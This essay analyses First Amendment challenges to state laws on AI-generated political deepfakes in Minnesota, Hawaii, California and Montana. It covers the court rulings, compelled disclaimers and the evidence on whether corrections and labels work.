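Better evidence would have to measure both how many viewers a correction reaches and how much it changes their minds. Suppose a candidate loses 2,000 votes because of a fake. If a correction reaches 40 percent of those voters and wins back three quarters of them, the candidate recovers 600 votes and still loses 1,400. A laboratory experiment in which every participant sees the correction measures only how well it persuades people who see it. Ellison's argument is mostly about how many voters a correction reaches, so even a very encouraging result would not fully answer it.

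The state would also need to estimate what its ban achieves. A group affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party posted the Taiwanese video, and a Minnesota county attorney could do little about such a group. If the ban mainly deters local satirists and partisans, it might save fewer votes than corrections do. Minnesota could reply that it wants both the ban and corrections, which is reasonable if corrections leave most of the damage in place, as in the example, but weak if they repair nearly all of it.

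Both sides also hired experts in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the California case. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked Ayers, a researcher whose past work includes an audit of statistics in medical journals, whether two features of X are effective against political deepfakes: Community Notes, which attaches corrections written by users to a post, and Grok, X's chatbot. They also asked Ayers to assess the claims of the opposing expert, R. Michael Alvarez (not the Alvarez of the Medal of Honor case).

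Community Notes is a more promising answer to Ellison than an ordinary fact-check, because later viewers see the correction with the video. It doesn't help people who watched before the note appeared or who saw a copy on another platform. How much it helps therefore depends on how quickly notes appear compared with how quickly a fake spreads.

Even strong evidence that corrections fail might not have saved California's law. The US District Court held that the law failed strict scrutiny partly because some of its provisions were underinclusive, meaning that they didn't restrict other speech that causes similar harm, and a state can't fix that problem with better expert testimony.

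## Hawaii, California and Montana: laws that require a disclaimer

Hawaii, California and Montana each prohibited certain political deepfakes but allowed them if they carried a notice that they were fake. So far, these laws have not done better in court than an outright ban like Minnesota's, though legislators might expect them to because people can still publish whatever they like by adding a label. Federal judges ruled against California's law in August 2025, Hawaii's in January 2026 and Montana's in September 2026.

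### Hawaii's Act 191

Governor Josh Green signed Act 191 in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out its terms. The law made it a crime to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people vote. The item had to show someone saying or doing something that never happened, convince a reasonable viewer, and come from AI or other "digital technology." It also had to be an "advertisement," which the law defined as almost any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side. (Bumper stickers were exempt.)

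The ban ran for about nine months, from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, or a felony if the offender intended to cause violence. The person depicted could sue for damages, and so could any organization representing voters whom the fake was likely to deceive. At a hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that the law covered even a direct message that only one person saw.

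A speaker could avoid all of this with a disclaimer saying that the media had been manipulated and showed something that did not occur. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout and be in letters at least as large as any other text. Audio had to begin and end with a spoken notice. Anyone who made the media from an existing picture or recording also had to cite the original.

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who posts about politics, sued in June 2025. O'Brien wanted to post an AI-generated image of Governor Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels." Act 191 would apparently have required her to add a notice in letters at least as large as those on the sign, and she said she would rather not post the image. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for both plaintiffs on January 30, 2026, three days before the next ban was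 due to start, and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law.

### Calvert's two lessons for lawmakers

In his March 2026 column on the case, Calvert draws two lessons for legislators. The first is to tailor laws narrowly. Park agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest in the integrity of its elections, even though the legislature had recorded no example of a deepfake affecting one. But she found that the state could protect elections while restricting less speech, for example by publishing its own corrections, keeping a database of deceptive content, or teaching voters to recognize fakes. Hawaii did not deny that such alternatives existed and argued only that they would work less well.

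Park had better evidence for education than for counterspeech. The state's own expert agreed that people with stronger media literacy are more likely to spot a deepfake, and objected only that teaching them would cost more than a ban. Park replied, quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency."

The experts disagreed about counterspeech. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. Calvert lists crowd-sourced fact-checking among the remedies that Park considered viable. Park is more cautious in her own finding. She writes that targeted counterspeech "appears to be" a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence," and doesn't explain why she preferred one expert to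 the other.

This could be a weak point on appeal. Park decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial, and a judge at that stage is not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence. Hawaii could argue that the experts' disagreement needed a trial. I doubt this would save the law, because the state had the burden of proof and Park had another reason that did not depend on the experts. Hawaii already has defamation law and prohibits lies about when, where and how to vote, and the state offered no evidence that these laws were insufficient. It had also argued that much of what Act 191 restricts is already defamation, which makes the new law look less necessary.

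The second lesson is to protect satire. Calvert relies on Hustler Magazine v. Falwell, in which Falwell sued the magazine over a parody liquor ad, claiming it had intentionally caused him emotional distress. The Supreme Court ruled against him. It pointed to the long history of harsh political cartoons, including one that showed George Washington as an ass, and said political debate would have been "considerably poorer without them."

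Hustler is slightly weaker support for the plaintiffs than the column suggests. Nobody could reasonably have believed the Falwell ad, as the jury found, while Act 191 applied only to fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe. The state relied on this difference to argue that the law did not cover the Bee's articles, since a reasonable person by definition does not take satire for fact.

Park rejected the argument. People had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, fact-checkers had investigated them, and O'Brien's images looked remarkably like the governor. Alvarez, the Medal of Honor case, protects satire this realistic as much as Hustler does.

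The Minnesota courts had accepted a similar argument from that state and held that Christopher Kohls could not sue. But Kohls had already put the word "parody" in his title, while O'Brien and the Bee refused to add Hawaii's disclaimer. Hawaii also never promised not to prosecute them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii, California and Montana, tells judges to accept a plaintiff's arguable reading of a statute at this stage.

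### Vagueness and one-sided enforcement

Park also found Act 191 unconstitutionally vague because of the phrase "reckless disregard of the risk," a finding Calvert does not mention. Before posting, a speaker had to estimate how likely the post was to hurt a candidate or change votes. A prosecutor would later make a separate estimate, perhaps influenced by which candidate they preferred.

This holding would not easily apply to Minnesota's law, which depends on whether the speaker intended to injure a candidate or influence an election. People generally know what they intend, whereas Hawaii's law required them to predict how strangers would behave.

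Park, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, also expected enforcement to be one-sided. The law covered both flattering and hostile fakes, but a candidate is unlikely to sue over a fake that wins votes. Park therefore thought the law would probably discriminate by viewpoint in practice, though not in its wording.

### Why a required label is compelled speech

Park's treatment of the disclaimer may be the most important part of the ruling for other states. She held that requiring it was itself a content-based regulation of speech and had to pass strict scrutiny. Hawaii had called the provision a safe harbor, but in her view it added a constitutional problem.

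The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In the classic case, West Virginia v. Barnette (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. A mandatory disclaimer is a smaller imposition, but it still requires speakers to include the government's words in their own message.

Courts are much more tolerant of required labels in commercial advertising. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio wanted the ad to say that these clients might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court allowed this. It reasoned that a seller has little constitutional interest in keeping such facts from customers. A state may therefore require factual and uncontroversial information about what is for sale if the requirement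 is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

In National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (NIFLA, 2018), the Court refused to extend this rule. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The notice did not describe the centers' own services, and abortion is a controversial subject. The Court held that the requirement changed the content of the centers' speech and probably violated the First Amendment.

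The Ninth Circuit has applied this reasoning broadly. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), which Park quotes, the court wrote that even a "pure 'transparency' measure" faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A satirical image of a governor is clearly non-commercial.

Campaign-finance law is harder to reconcile with this. Political ads have long had to disclose who paid for them, and the Supreme Court upheld such rules 8–1 in Citizens United v. FEC (2010), which also freed corporations to spend money on elections. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, a test that is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. The government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure requirement and a sufficiently important interest.

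A "paid for by" notice identifies the speaker without commenting on the message, whereas Hawaii's disclaimer told viewers that what they were watching did not happen. Act 191 also covered private messages that nobody had paid to distribute. These differences make it harder for a state to argue that a court should treat such a disclaimer like a "paid for by" notice, even though both give voters useful information in political messages. A state would have a much stronger case for the milder test if it required only a short "made with AI" line on paid ads, although X Corp. could still be an obstacle in the western states.

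Calvert doesn't discuss compelled speech in his column, but he has elsewhere. In a 2019 article in the Washington and Lee Law Review, he argued that two 2018 rulings, NIFLA and one on union fees, had made an already confused area of law worse. His 2020 article in a Fordham law journal took much the same approach to compelled speech as his *Scrutiny Muddle* article, letting the values at stake decide the level of scrutiny. One could fairly extrapolate that a small notice on a campaign's television ad could face a milder test than a giant notice on a joke, though he has not taken that position on deepfakes.

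### California's label for satire

California's AB 2839 prohibited deceptive altered content in political ads within 120 days of an election unless it was labeled "manipulated," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Satire was exempt only if it also carried a label.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 but left in force its requirement of a spoken disclosure for audio-only content. In August 2025 he ruled for the plaintiffs, who included Kohls and the Babylon Bee, and found the labeling requirement for satire unconstitutional. "Put simply," he wrote, "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." According to Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, the size requirements meant the disclaimer would fill a phone's whole screen.

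Given the objection about size, a spoken notice might have seemed milder in 2024 because it takes only a few seconds, whereas text that covers the screen leaves nothing to watch. But announcing that a recording is fake before it starts could spoil the joke just as thoroughly.

Mendez's claim is also a little too broad. Kohls labeled his own Harris video a parody, so some jokes evidently still work with a label. But Kohls chose the label's wording and placement, and a label is more likely to spoil deadpan satire.

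### Montana's mailers

Montana's 2025 law required a much smaller label, but a judge still ruled it likely unconstitutional. The law covers AI-generated content, distributed within 60 days of an election, that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either "or otherwise deceive a voter," as quoted in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The label needs only bold 12-point type on a printed mailer and at least 4 percent of the picture's height on video, according to the text published by the Montana Legislature.

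The dispute began with mailers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican legislator. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the committee's lawyers, describes AI-generated images of candidates holding pride flags and wearing preferred-pronoun pins, which the committee meant as symbols of bills the candidates had supported. To criticize a vote to raise gas taxes, another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump.

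Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who began investigating. One of them, Carlson, defended the complaint in a text message, saying "the mailer was false and the sender broke the law," as quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

The committee and Bartel sued on May 6, 2026. Shortly before a hearing on August 21, Gallus said he would dismiss the complaints. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, the lawyers thought the state was trying to avoid a ruling. Judge Susan Watters held that his promise did not end the case. The plaintiffs still had reason to fear enforcement, especially because they were planning more ads for the general election.

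Watters granted a preliminary injunction on September 16. According to AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law was based on viewpoint as well as content. The words "intent to injure the reputation" help explain this finding, since the law can cover an attack on a candidate where it would not cover praise. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

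The injunction protects only Bartel and the committee. Watters cited Trump v. CASA, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricts injunctions protecting people who are not parties to the case. Other Montanans who published similar mailers before the November election still had to label them or risk a penalty. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that Watters's order covers both the commissioner and the attorney general. The order is preliminary, so Montana can still defend the law later. Park's order, by contrast, stops Hawaii's officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone.

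Montana's label is small, but its wording could mislead readers. The sender must state that the item "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." If a candidate really did vote for the bill that the pride flag represents, the label would be accurate about the picture, but a reader could easily conclude that the accusation about the vote is false too. According to the lawsuit, the requirement is itself unconstitutional because it makes political speakers brand their own protected speech.

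Carlson also has a point. Nobody thinks a candidate pumped banknotes out of a gas pump, but a voter could easily believe that a candidate had posed with a flag. A label such as "image created with AI" would give that voter the necessary information without addressing whether the message is true. Montana's law instead prescribes its own sentence.

### Whether labels are a workable compromise

Defenders of disclaimer laws argue that a label informs voters while leaving the speech available. That should help the laws survive strict scrutiny, because a label restricts less speech than a ban. A court reviewing Minnesota's law could cite labeling as an alternative the state should have tried.

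The laws in Hawaii, California and Montana combined label requirements with bans. In Hawaii, someone who posted a believable fake without the required disclaimer could face criminal charges, even if it was a harmless joke. A state could instead require a brief, neutral notice on paid political ads and enforce it with modest fines. A separate California law comes closer to this by requiring candidates and political action committees to disclose their use of AI in ads. The Los Angeles Times reported that this law remained law when Mendez blocked AB 2839 in October 2024.

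It is less clear how much any label would accomplish. Satirists and established campaigns would mostly comply, but someone who makes a fake robocall to keep voters at home would not. Defenders of these laws can point out that a missing label is easier to prove than an intent to deceive. That would make prosecutions easier, including prosecutions over unlabeled jokes.

Labels can also have unintended effects. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at New York University found that AI disclaimers made viewers think less of the candidate whose ad carried them. Voters have seen far more AI-generated material since then, so the effect may be different now. If it persists, a campaign that used AI only to draw a background would hurt its candidate by saying so, and would have a reason to leave the label off. The effect would also make the label harder to defend in court as neutral information.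 A state would have to show that viewers stopped believing the fake, and a lower opinion of the advertiser isn't evidence of that.
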